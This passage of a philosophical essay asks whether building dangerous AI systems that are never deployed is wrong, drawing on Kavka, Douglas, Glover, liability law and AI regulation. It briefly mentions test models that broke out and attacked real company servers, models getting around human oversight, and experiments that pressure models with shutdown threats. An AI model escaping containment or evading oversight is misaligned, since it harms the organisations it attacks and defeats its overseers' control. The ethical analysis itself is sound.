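2. It carries only a small risk that the country will ever retaliate.
3. When so much is at stake, and the risk of doing something evil is small, it is right to do whatever has the best expected result.
4. So it is right to form the intention, although it would be wrong to carry it out.

Kavka argues that an intention can have effects even if no one acts on it. If a deterrent intention works, the occasion for acting on it never comes. The people who form it may have no desire to retaliate and want only to have the intention, because it protects them.

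Someone who thinks that only a person's character and will matter morally can reject step 3, and Kavka admits that his argument won't persuade them. But opponents of deterrence don't have to rely on the argument from wrongful intentions. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, believes there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence but that this argument isn't one of them.

The builder of a dangerous AI system doesn't have to settle this dispute. The country in Kavka's example intends to use its weapons if attacked, whereas she doesn't intend to use her system under any conditions. Even if Kavka is wrong and the Wrongful Intentions Principle has no exceptions, the builder hasn't violated it. She also has no reason to make anyone think she might use the system, because her research is just as informative if everyone knows she won't. A deterrent, by contrast, fails if the enemy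 learns that nobody will use it.

Only a builder who has firmly ruled out use can make this defence. A company that stores a cyberattack model in case a rival attacks has the same kind of conditional intention as Kavka's country. A company that plans to reconsider in six months hasn't ruled out use either.

Kavka also distinguishes between two ways of risking a death. A driver who speeds to get a sick passenger to hospital risks killing someone by accident. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang risks becoming someone who kills on purpose. A builder who knows that she may later be tempted to release her system is more like the youth. Perfect containment removes this risk only if it would also prevent her from releasing the system.

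### What the work does to the builder

A virtue ethicist, who judges conduct by the character it shows and forms, could object even if the builder intends no harm. The builder might be doing the work for bad reasons, or it might make her a worse person.

Kavka discusses an extreme case of the first worry. A good and rational person can't simply decide to intend something she knows would be wrong, so to make a deterrent threat sincerely, she would first have to corrupt herself, perhaps through re-education. Kavka's argument implies that this could be the right thing to do, yet most people believe it is wrong to make oneself less virtuous on purpose. He suspects that we would most admire someone who sincerely tried to corrupt himself to prevent a disaster but failed.

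The builder doesn't need to become willing to hurt anyone. But if she spends months writing cruel replies to train a cruel model, she may come to find cruelty less shocking. In a footnote, Kavka mentions cases where people who value virtue might accept such a change. A doctor suppresses her normal sympathy so that she can treat patients in pain. A social worker joins a gang to reform it, expecting to pick up some of its values. The builder's case resembles the social worker's, because any hardening is a side effect of her work rather than a means to it. Plenty of crime novelists also seem to be kind people, so it is far from certain that she would harden at all.

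Bad motives are harder to excuse on the grounds that a system will never be deployed. Suppose two people build the same malicious agent and lock it away. One wants to test a defence against it, while the other enjoys imagining what it would do to its victims. Neither has harmed anyone, but most people would think worse of the second. A defender of the no-deployment argument can reply that this criticises the person and not what they built, since the two agents are identical. Kavka gives this reply some support, because he concludes that judging people and judging acts are largely separate.

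The virtue ethicist can answer that the two judgements usually agree, and that Kavka had to imagine a very unusual situation to separate them. In ordinary cases, asking whether a good person would do an act is a good test of it. A good person might build a dangerous system to learn something important that she couldn't learn more safely, but she wouldn't build one for fun or to enjoy the thought of people suffering. If this is right, premise 1 is false in both senses, because some designs are objectionable even though nobody will run them. But the objection applies only to malicious and frivolous projects, so a researcher with a serious purpose can accept it and continue the work.

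### Whether a hidden system can insult people

Suppose a company trains a model to score people's worth by their ethnicity, tests it only on invented names and never deploys it. No real person is scored or loses a job. Members of a group that the model ranks low might still feel insulted if they heard about it, and that would be reasonable.

Some critics of the Stanford study made a similar complaint. Gelman and colleagues describe "gaydar", the supposed ability to recognise gay people on sight, as something that members of an oppressed group developed to find one another. They write that laboratory studies turned gay people from "the protagonists of the story" into "research objects". Sandelson (2018) objects to the assumption that sexual orientation is fixed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare the study to physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces, which they say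 has made prejudice look scientific in every era.

Researchers can reply that studying people always involves some objectification, as Gelman and colleagues accept. A system's message also depends on why someone made it. A researcher who builds a racist hiring program to show employers how easily such programs can arise isn't endorsing its rankings. Not everyone in the group felt insulted by the Stanford study. KQED quotes Alex Bollinger, a writer for LGBTQ Nation, who urged "curiosity instead of judgment".

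People who felt insulted by Wang and Kosinski's paper had better reason to object to its speculation about gay people than to the classifier. Wang and Kosinski wrote that their results gave "strong support" to a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, and they speculated about whether gay men naturally have less facial hair. They could say that they were giving a warning about privacy, not describing what gay people are like, but the warning needed neither claim. In the *Author Note*, they say that the study "is not about sexual orientation or its origins", which is hard to reconcile with those passages.

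Building a secret model can still insult people, although a defender can argue that an insult needs an audience and the model has none outside the company. People can insult a colleague behind her back as long as somebody hears it. Similarly, if the staff who built the ethnic scoring model believe its scores, they are expressing contempt to one another, and the people they rank have a complaint even if they never learn of it. That complaint is mainly about the contempt, which would be just as bad if the staff had written the ranking on a whiteboard. The complaint has little force against a researcher who doesn't believe the scores and is trying to stop others from using such a model.

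### Whether the system could suffer

An AI system that can suffer could do so during training and testing, even if it is never deployed. This is an objection to use in the wide sense, which includes both, so it doesn't apply to a design that exists only on paper.

Nobody knows whether an AI system could suffer. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) distinguish consciousness from sentience, which means having experiences that feel good or bad. Many philosophers think that any sentient being matters morally for its own sake. Butlin and Lappas saw little reason to believe that any AI system at the time was conscious, but they thought it might soon be possible to build one that was.

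They base this partly on an earlier study that Butlin co-wrote. It listed 14 features that would make a system more likely to be conscious. It found no system with more than a few, but concluded that developers could probably build most of them with existing techniques. The study assumed that the right computations are enough for consciousness, but the neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects this and thinks that only living things can be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2023 that there was at least a 25% chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade, though he warned against taking the exact number too seriously.

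In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium on research into AI consciousness. According to Butlin and Lappas, he reasoned that such research could help malicious or careless people build systems that suffer. They disagree because the research could also prevent suffering. If scientists learned what consciousness requires, companies could build useful systems that lack it. Companies might also create conscious systems by accident while trying to make more capable ones, and a moratorium on studying consciousness wouldn't stop that.

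Butlin and Lappas would allow an organisation to develop a conscious system only if this contributed significantly to preventing mistreatment of such systems or to understanding their risks and benefits, and only if the organisation had effective ways to minimise suffering. They say it should also proceed gradually, consult outside experts, share what it learns without helping irresponsible people to copy the system, and avoid overstating what it knows about consciousness.

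A promise not to release the system has some value here. Butlin and Lappas recommend running fewer copies for less time, and think that deploying probably conscious systems on a large scale is very unlikely to be justified. But a laboratory can run an unreleased system many times too. Let $c$ be the probability that a system can suffer, $s$ the amount it would suffer in each test if it can, and $N$ the number of tests. The expected suffering is

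$$c \times s \times N.$$

Nobody can reliably estimate $c$, but halving the number of tests halves the expected suffering whatever $c$ is. Butlin and Lappas suggest learning from the rules for animal experiments, under which researchers should replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and refine procedures to cause less harm.

Concern for the system can also conflict with concern for the public. Deleting the weights would protect the public from the risk that someone steals them or that the builder later decides to deploy the system. But Butlin and Lappas ask whether destroying an AI system that matters morally would be comparable to killing an animal. A builder who took this possibility seriously might prefer to store the weights.

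A promise not to deploy an AI system does little for the system itself, as one proposal illustrates. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, suggests giving AI systems an invented worldview he calls Simulation Theology, in which the universe is a simulation that its creator runs because humanity produces useful data. The creator sees everything an AI does and may end the simulation, and the AI with it, if humanity stops being useful. An AI that believed this would have its own reason to protect people. Habdank hasn't tested the idea, but he describes experiments that would compare models trained on the whole worldview with models trained on parts of it or on alternatives.

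One experiment would use models that researchers had first trained to pursue harmful goals. Habdank says researchers should contain these models and not deploy them, because they could do harm if released. He is concerned for the models' own welfare in two other experiments. In one, researchers would train a model under a threat of shutdown or punishment. In the other, they would press a model to give up the worldview by offering it incentives and sending it fake messages from the creator. If a model has interests that matter, these experiments could wrong it even if it never left the laboratory.

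Habdank recommends using threats and pressure no more than the result requires. He also wants outsiders to review the plan, because the investigators would be deciding what the result requires while hoping to confirm their hypothesis. He leaves open what moral standing the models have and who should decide this.

A builder can fairly reply that other AI systems might suffer too. A friendly AI tutor might suffer as easily as a model trained to lie, and its owner would run it far more often. If the mere possibility of suffering made it wrong to build a system, nearly all AI development would be wrong. It is more reasonable for a builder to let the uncertainty affect how she tests the system. If she can learn as much by using a mild threat as a severe one, she loses nothing by using the mild one, even if the model can't feel anything.

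## What builders are responsible for

At a conference on AI and ethics in New Orleans in February 2018, the computer scientist Hau Chan presented a program that labels crimes as gang-related. Audience members asked what would happen to someone the program wrongly labelled a gang member. Hutson reports in *Artificial intelligence could identify gang crimes* that Chan replied he couldn't be sure how anyone would use the tool. "I'm just an engineer," he said. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, quoted a song about the rocket scientist Wernher von Braun, "Once the rockets are up, who cares where they come down?", and walked out.

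Chan was saying that the program's use was somebody else's responsibility. This differs from the no-deployment argument, because he didn't claim that nobody would use the program. But a builder who has promised not to deploy her system may need the same defence if it leaves her control. She can say that she didn't release it, and that the people to blame are the thief who took it, the colleague who reused it or the new chief executive who sold it.

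*Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018) describes this as a common attitude among engineers. When critics said that the gang-crime program could harm minority communities, one of its senior authors answered, "It's basic research". Another computer scientist, criticized for facial recognition software, said that anything can be used for good or bad. That is true, but some uses are much more likely than others.

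### Contribution, foresight and control

People usually blame someone for a harm only if she contributed to it, could have foreseen it and had some control over whether it happened.

Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, distinguishes causal from moral responsibility. Blame requires some causal connection, but people are not to blame for everything they help to cause. If a thief steals a model's weights, the builder who trained the model contributed to the theft, but so did whoever taught the thief to read. If only the builder is to blame, it must be because of what she could foresee and control.

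A builder can be responsible for harm without foreseeing the details. Chan couldn't know which police force might use the program or whom it would mislabel. When *Science* asked one of his co-authors, the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, about its uses, he said it was "kind of hard to say at the moment", according to Futurism's *New Crime-Predicting AI May Be Prone to Bias Just Like Humans*. But police were the obvious users, and false labels were an obvious risk. The team had trained the program on Los Angeles police records of more than 50,000 crimes, and Hutson explains that it classified a crime by the main weapon, the number of suspects, the neighbourhood and the type of location.

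Control is harder to judge because it changes over time. A builder can't stop a thief who has already copied the weights, but she could have declined to build the model, guarded it better or deleted it sooner. A driver who never has his brakes checked can't stop the car when they fail, but people still blame him for the crash.

### Whether someone else's choice cancels the builder's responsibility

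In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a widespread view, in law and outside it, that a free and deliberate act by another person usually breaks the chain of causes. If a guest steals a kitchen knife and stabs someone, most people trace the death to the guest and no further. Without a limit like this, everyone would be responsible for the choices of countless strangers.

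But the limit has exceptions, and one closely fits the case of a stolen model. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a supervised trip to an island slipped away at night while their three guards were asleep. They took one yacht and damaged another. The Home Office argued that it couldn't be liable for what the offenders had chosen to do. The House of Lords disagreed, because the guards' job was to prevent an escape, and damage to nearby boats was to be expected if they failed. A builder who has undertaken to keep a dangerous system locked up is in a similar position, and can hardly excuse bad security by pointing out that a thief took advantage of it.

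English law is stricter still about some dangerous things. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held him liable although he hadn't been careless himself. Courts later made an exception for acts of strangers that the owner couldn't reasonably have guarded against. So even under this rule, a builder with excellent security would have some defence if a foreign intelligence service stole her system.

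If the system does the damage by itself, the builder cannot use another person's decision as a defence, because none came between her test and the harm. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers may be making choices in some sense, but nobody can punish it or claim compensation from it, and it is doubtful whether it can deserve blame.

The table applies these conditions to the main ways a system can escape. The last column is a judgement that could change with the facts of a case.

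| What happens | Could the builder foresee it? | What could she control? | How much falls on her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system breaks out during her own test | Yes, certainly since July 2026 | Isolation, monitoring and whether to run the test | Most of it |
| A criminal copies poorly guarded weights | Yes | Security, and how long she keeps the weights | A lot |
| A powerful state copies well-guarded weights | As a small risk | Mainly whether to build and keep the model | Little, if the project was worth that risk |
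| Her employer releases the system over her objections | Often | Whether to build it, and whether to warn people | Some, and more if she had reason to expect it |
| A stranger builds a copy from her published method | Usually | What she publishes | A lot if she published most of the work |

Shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%. If two people were both supposed to check that a door was locked, and neither did, each is fully at fault when a burglar gets in, and the burglar is too. So even if a thief who steals an AI system is entirely to blame for the theft, its builder may also be to blame.

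### Bridgman's case for freedom

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, thought society shouldn't hold scientists responsible for what others do with their discoveries. He wrote that understanding nature takes everything people have, so "artificial limitations of tools or subject matter are unthinkable". In 1948, *Time* magazine quoted him on the atomic bomb: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

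Jalloh (2024) explains in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* that Douglas finds two arguments in Bridgman. The stronger is that knowledge is worth more than anything else, so no harm could justify holding scientists back. The weaker is that knowledge is very valuable, and that science would work badly if scientists had to worry about consequences.

Douglas replies that nobody really believes the first argument. Testing chemicals on children would teach scientists a lot about how the chemicals affect the body, but no decent parent would volunteer their child. Knowledge is one good among several, and people have to weigh it against the others.

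Her reply to the weaker argument begins with defence lawyers, who don't have to report a past crime that a client has confessed to them. They are exempt because the legal system gives the police and prosecutors the job of uncovering crimes. Nobody in science has an equivalent job. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Hans Bethe worked out that it couldn't. Hardly anyone outside the project could have raised the question or answered it.

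Society could appoint people to consider the consequences of research on scientists' behalf, but Douglas thinks scientists would hate the result. Researchers make risky choices throughout a project, so the overseers would have to follow it from start to finish and have the power to change it at each stage. Scientists who didn't want to think about consequences themselves would have to let others make their decisions, and so lose the freedom Bridgman defended.

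This argument is convincing, and it applies especially strongly to AI companies, because only their own staff know what an unreleased model can do. If a company objects to close outside supervision and also denies that its engineers have to think about misuse, nobody is left to think about it.

Bridgman's conduct was more careful than his slogans. In 1946, before American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to Bethe about the possibility that a bomb might make the ocean explode. He feared that the public might suppress science altogether if it later learned that scientists had taken such a chance without every possible safeguard. He said this concerned him more than the explosion itself, which would hardly matter to "a world of dead men". He had also worked on the atomic bomb, and his measurements of how uranium and plutonium behave under high pressure contributed to the type of bomb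 that destroyed Nagasaki.

Jalloh argues that Bridgman was consistent. On his reading, Bridgman was making a claim about which values belong inside science. When a physicist judges whether a theory is true, only intellectual honesty counts, not the theory's effects on society. She may still choose to take on social duties, as a citizen or out of self-interest, and may use her science to support a war effort.

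This version is much easier to accept, but it does little to excuse a builder. Whether a model can plan a cyberattack is a question of fact, and the answer shouldn't depend on what anyone wants it to be. But the builder also trains the model, connects it to a network and keeps a copy, and these actions can hurt people who have no interest in her research. She is still personally responsible for those actions, even if they are irrelevant to her work as a scientist.

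J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had studied under Bridgman and led the laboratory that designed the bomb, was more troubled. In *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he wrote that "the physicists have known sin". Yet he thought that scientists cannot tell what their work will eventually do for other people, and that taking responsibility for its results had always been ineffective. He believed a scientist's true responsibility was to the integrity of science.

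Oppenheimer's view surely holds for much of physics, since nobody studying the atom in 1910 could have been expected to foresee Hiroshima. But someone who trains a model to attack computer networks knows roughly what anyone who stole it would do with it. If scientists have little influence over how others use their results, they have more reason to be careful about what they build, because building may be the last step they control.

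The professional consensus has since moved towards Douglas's view. Douglas (2021) writes in *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* that recent statements on scientists' duties link research freedom with social responsibility, whereas earlier thinkers treated the two as opposed.

### Recklessness and negligence

If scientists have no exemption, the ordinary standards apply. Douglas takes her account of them from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A person is *reckless* if she knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, and *negligent* if she creates one without realising it but should have known better. Suppose a farmer burns the brush off his field in a dry summer and the fire spreads to his neighbours. He was negligent if he never thought about how to control it, and reckless if he thought about it and didn't care. Either way, he is responsible for the damage, even though he only wanted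 to clear his field.

A builder whose work causes harm is reckless or negligent only if the risk she took was unreasonable. That depends on what she hoped to learn and whether she had a safer way to learn it. Douglas thinks most research should continue, sometimes with changes to make it safer.

Judging what an ordinary person should have foreseen can be hard. Douglas thinks it is easier with scientists, because they belong to close communities that constantly discuss what their work could lead to. A builder's excuses therefore get weaker as her field learns more. Before 2026 she might have said that nobody expected a model in a test to attack a real company, but she can't say that since the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nor can she plead ignorance about the theft of model weights, given how much researchers have published on protecting them.

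Some of the researchers in Happe and Cito's audit of hacking agents mentioned dual use but reported no concrete measure against misuse, so they can't say that the danger never occurred to them. If it was unreasonable to release those agents without such a measure, these researchers were closer to reckless than negligent. Those who never mentioned misuse might be guilty only of negligence. Thinking about a danger is supposed to lead to doing something about it, which supports the harsher judgment even though it seems unfair to researchers who discuss risks and could tempt people to keep quiet about them.

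According to Feinberg, people can be negligent by misjudging a risk through haste or poor judgement, or by not paying attention to what they are doing. OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert but underestimated the risk, while Anthropic and its contractor failed to notice that their models were online. Whether either mistake was negligent depends on what a reasonably careful person would have done with the same information.

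### "If I don't, someone else will"

A builder might accept all this and still say that refusing would not have made the world any safer, because another laboratory would have built the same system.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover took this excuse seriously in a paper on arguments of the form "it makes no difference whether or not I do it" (Glover 1975). Most people find the excuse shabby, but Glover points out that anyone who thinks only consequences matter will find it very hard to refute. Such a person has to compare what happens if she acts with what happens if she doesn't, and if the two are the same, she seems to have no reason to refuse.

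The comparison often comes out differently once someone does the sum. Suppose a builder's system would cause an expected harm of $h$. If she refuses, there is a probability $r$ that another group steps in and builds one with an expected harm of $k$. Her refusal then prevents

$$h - r \times k.$$

Suppose a builder's system and a rival group's system would each cause 100 units of harm. If the rivals are 90% likely to build theirs when she refuses, refusing still prevents 10 units of expected harm. She may reply that she is more careful than her rivals, so their system would cause more harm than hers. If theirs would cause 150 units, going ahead leads to less expected harm than refusing, but only if the chance that they would build it after she refuses is above two thirds.

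The sum also assumes that the other group builds its system *instead of* hers. That makes sense for a job, which only one person can fill, as in Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who needs work and hears of a post in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates such weapons, but if he turns the post down, it will go to someone who would do the research with more enthusiasm. Williams thought that even if George ought to take the post, a theory that makes the answer obvious leaves out how much a person's own commitments matter to what he should do.

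Several laboratories can usually each build their own dangerous AI system, so a builder who refuses prevents all of the harm that hers would add, even if a rival builds one anyway. Suppose nine laboratories already hold the weights of similar systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of a leak this year. The chance of at least one leak is about 8.6%. A tenth laboratory raises it to about 9.6%, an increase of about 0.9 percentage points before rounding, which is nearly the 1% risk it would create if it were the only one. "Someone else has already built it" is a good excuse only if the other system is already out of its developer's control, as when equivalent weights are free to download.

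The excuse is also odd when many people use it at once. Each of ten laboratories might truthfully say that another would build the system if it didn't, yet if all ten refused, nobody would build it. Each laboratory needs to know whether the others would refuse too, which is hard to find out while their projects are secret.

### Many hands

In a large company, an engineer can also say that her own part was too small to matter. So many people may contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible for it. Political theorists call this *the problem of many hands*, a phrase Dennis Thompson introduced in a 1980 article about public officials.

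The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, followed from separate decisions about training, safeguards, isolation and monitoring. Each decision might look minor or defensible by itself, and perhaps nobody understood how they fitted together. In Anthropic's incidents, two companies shared the responsibility.

Glover uses a thought experiment to answer the claim that a tiny contribution does no harm. A hundred bandits enter a village of a hundred people, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers are just as hungry as before, but each bandit tells himself that he has harmed nobody because no villager could notice the loss of one bean. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a fraction of the harm.

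Risks in a laboratory can add up in the same way. If 50 engineers each skip a check, and each skipped check raises the chance of escape by 0.02 percentage points, together they raise it by one percentage point. If an escape would do 10,000 units of harm, each engineer adds 2 units of expected harm and the group adds 100.

Engineers seldom share responsibility equally, because some know more than others or have the power to stop the work. A manager who can cancel a test bears more responsibility for it than a programmer who wrote one of its tools and was told the test would run offline. It also matters whether the programmer asked how the test would be run.

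Douglas (2014), in *The moral terrain of science*, asks whether an individual or the community should bear each responsibility. Politi, in *The collective responsibilities of science*, argues that scientists' duties to knowledge and to society can be reconciled at the collective level, since an individual may have no guidance on which to put first. A company could apply this by having a few people specialise in safety while the engineers concentrate on research. This is reasonable, and similar to the arrangement that protects defence lawyers, provided that the safety staff know what the engineers are doing and can stop it. If they can only advise, they can't act on the concerns the engineers have left to them.

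The company should also answer for the whole project. It hired the staff, divided the work among them and benefits from the result, and it can compensate victims when no employee could. It can also make blame easier to assign by naming one person who must approve a test and one who must end it if something goes wrong, before the test begins.

### Leaving and speaking up

An employee who thinks a project has become wrong can leave. The physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos from Britain in 1944 to work on the atomic bomb. Like Szilard, he thought the Allies needed one to deter Germany. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their project, and he asked to go home. Security officers suspected him of being a Soviet spy. He was allowed to leave on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving.

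Rotblat's departure ended his own contribution, but the others finished the bomb. He couldn't even set an example, because secrecy kept his colleagues from knowing that he had left on principle. If only consequences count, it is hard to say what he achieved that year. But unlike most people on the project, he kept checking whether his reason for joining still held, and he stopped when it didn't.

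He had far more influence later, when he campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. In his acceptance speech he suggested an oath for scientists like the one doctors take. He said it was immoral for scientists to think that they only have to publish their results and can leave the use of them to the public, because this attitude "eschews personal responsibility for the likely consequences of one's actions".

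Critics worry that such oaths would make scientists look good without changing what they do, and that opponents of a line of research could use the oaths to shut it down. Green cites a little evidence for the first worry, a small experiment in which showing software engineers their profession's code of ethics had no effect on their behaviour.

Another option is to stay and object. In July 2026, employees of AI companies did this in *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about how fast the industry was moving. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) compares the AI researchers who are raising alarms with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who also saw the dangers early but felt they lacked the power to impose limits.

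Unlike Rotblat, the employees could speak in public. They also kept their access to the work, so they might notice a danger that outsiders would miss. But they went on contributing to systems that worried them, and writing a letter can become a way to feel better about doing so. Szilard's petition is a discouraging precedent, since it never reached the president.

Whether the employee should stay or resign depends on what she can still influence. If her objections might delay a test or improve its isolation, staying could protect more people than leaving. If her managers have stopped listening, she contributes only her labour by staying. Neither choice makes the model she has already built safer, and she may be the only person who remembers where its copies are.

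### Duties that remain after building

Even if a builder was right to create a system, she has duties for as long as it exists, just as a farmer who lights a fire for good reason still can't leave it unattended.

- She has to secure it, with protection that matches what the system could do in the wrong hands. She should review that protection regularly.
- She has to disclose that it exists to someone outside her team who could act on the information. This might be a regulator or an independent evaluator. She doesn't have to publish the method, and often shouldn't.
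- She has to warn people when something goes wrong. An organisation whose computers her agent has entered needs to know quickly, so that it can change its passwords and look for damage. Other laboratories need to know if they might have the same weakness.
- She has to delete the system once the reason for keeping it has gone, unless there is a strong reason to wait.

These duties can conflict. A warning may draw thieves to a model that few people had heard of, and deleting a model quickly may destroy the evidence that would explain an accident. Protecting the people already in danger should usually come first. A builder can warn a company about a break-in privately and in detail, and tell everyone else less.

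A builder's duties also depend on what she controls. An engineer who has changed jobs can no longer delete anything, so that duty passes to her former employer. But she should still warn somebody if she learns that the employer has left the weights on an open server. Laws that protect whistleblowers matter partly because confidentiality agreements could otherwise stop her from giving that warning.

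### Laws about use and laws about building

Some laws apply only once someone uses a system, but others apply earlier, which one wouldn't expect if builders had nothing to answer for before use.

The European Union's AI Act mostly does not apply to an AI system or model until someone places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Even the Act's outright bans are limited in a similar way. It prohibits selling, putting into service or using a system for certain kinds of social scoring, but a laboratory can apparently build and study one without breaking that ban.

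The exclusions are narrower than they look. Under the Act, a company can put a system into service just by using it for its intended purpose. Once staff rely on an unreleased system for their ordinary work, the company can't invoke Article 2(8). Nor can it easily invoke Article 2(6), because a system that also writes the company's software isn't solely for research. Article 2(8) doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions either. It is less clear what happens when a laboratory test reaches the real world by mistake. Other European law, including the rules on personal data, still applies, so people whose photographs are in a training set may have a legal complaint before the system has done anything.

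California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, applies earlier, to developers who have trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, such as a model getting around human oversight. The plan must also explain how they protect unreleased weights. They must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from developing, storing, using or deploying a model, so weights that nobody runs can still count as a source of risk.

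However, SB 53 mostly requires developers to have a plan, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't prohibit building anything. It also doesn't cover many of the systems discussed here. For example, a small research group that trains a modest model to attack hospitals would fall below both thresholds.

The Biological Weapons Convention goes furthest. In Article I, each member state promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same article covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. It doesn't mention use, but the members have since agreed that the convention bans that too. A government that produced anthrax for bombs would break the treaty as soon as it started, even if it sincerely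 promised never to use the bombs.

| Rule | When its main duties begin | What it requires for something that nobody will release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sale, putting into service or use | Little, unless the developer puts it to work or tests it in the real world |
| SB 53 | Training a very large model | A published plan, protected weights and reports on internal use |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Development | A peaceful justification, without which it is forbidden |

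The convention allows defensive research, so a laboratory may keep a small amount of a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine. But it can be hard to tell which work is defensive. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it would work. The agency hadn't filled it with germs and had no plan to use it as a weapon. American officials called the work defensive, while critics thought the convention prohibited building such a device for any reason. AI researchers who train a malicious model to study the threat could easily end up in the same argument.

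### Why the rules differ

The AI Act's duties begin when a system enters the market partly because the Act grew out of European product safety rules, which exist so that goods can move safely between member states. That starting point suits products like the toys in METR's comparison. The timing of the duties is therefore weak evidence about whether European lawmakers considered unreleased systems harmless.

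The case for banning the development of a technology depends partly on the balance of its peaceful and harmful uses. An anthrax bomb has almost no peaceful use, so society would lose very little by banning people from making one. AI developers use much the same methods to train a tutor, a drug-discovery tool and a hacking agent, and they may not know what a model can do until they have trained it. A ban on developing any AI system that might be dangerous would therefore stop a great deal of useful work.

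The time between building and harm also matters. A government can recall a faulty toaster after the first few fires, but a state with a stockpile of biological weapons could start an epidemic before anyone had time to object. When harm is that fast and hard to reverse, the last good opportunity to prevent it may be before the weapon exists. A stockpile also frightens other countries into building their own, so it can do damage even if its owner never uses it.

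By these standards, AI systems fall into different categories. The sepsis tool that failed in hospitals is like the toaster, and rules about use are enough for it. A model trained to attack power grids is closer to the stockpile. It has few peaceful uses, a thief could run it within hours, and nobody could recall the copies. News that one company or country had built it might lead others to build theirs. A law that applied only once somebody used such a model would probably come too late. A ban on building it would hardly restrict other researchers if, like the convention, it exempted defensive work that somebody outside the laboratory had checked.
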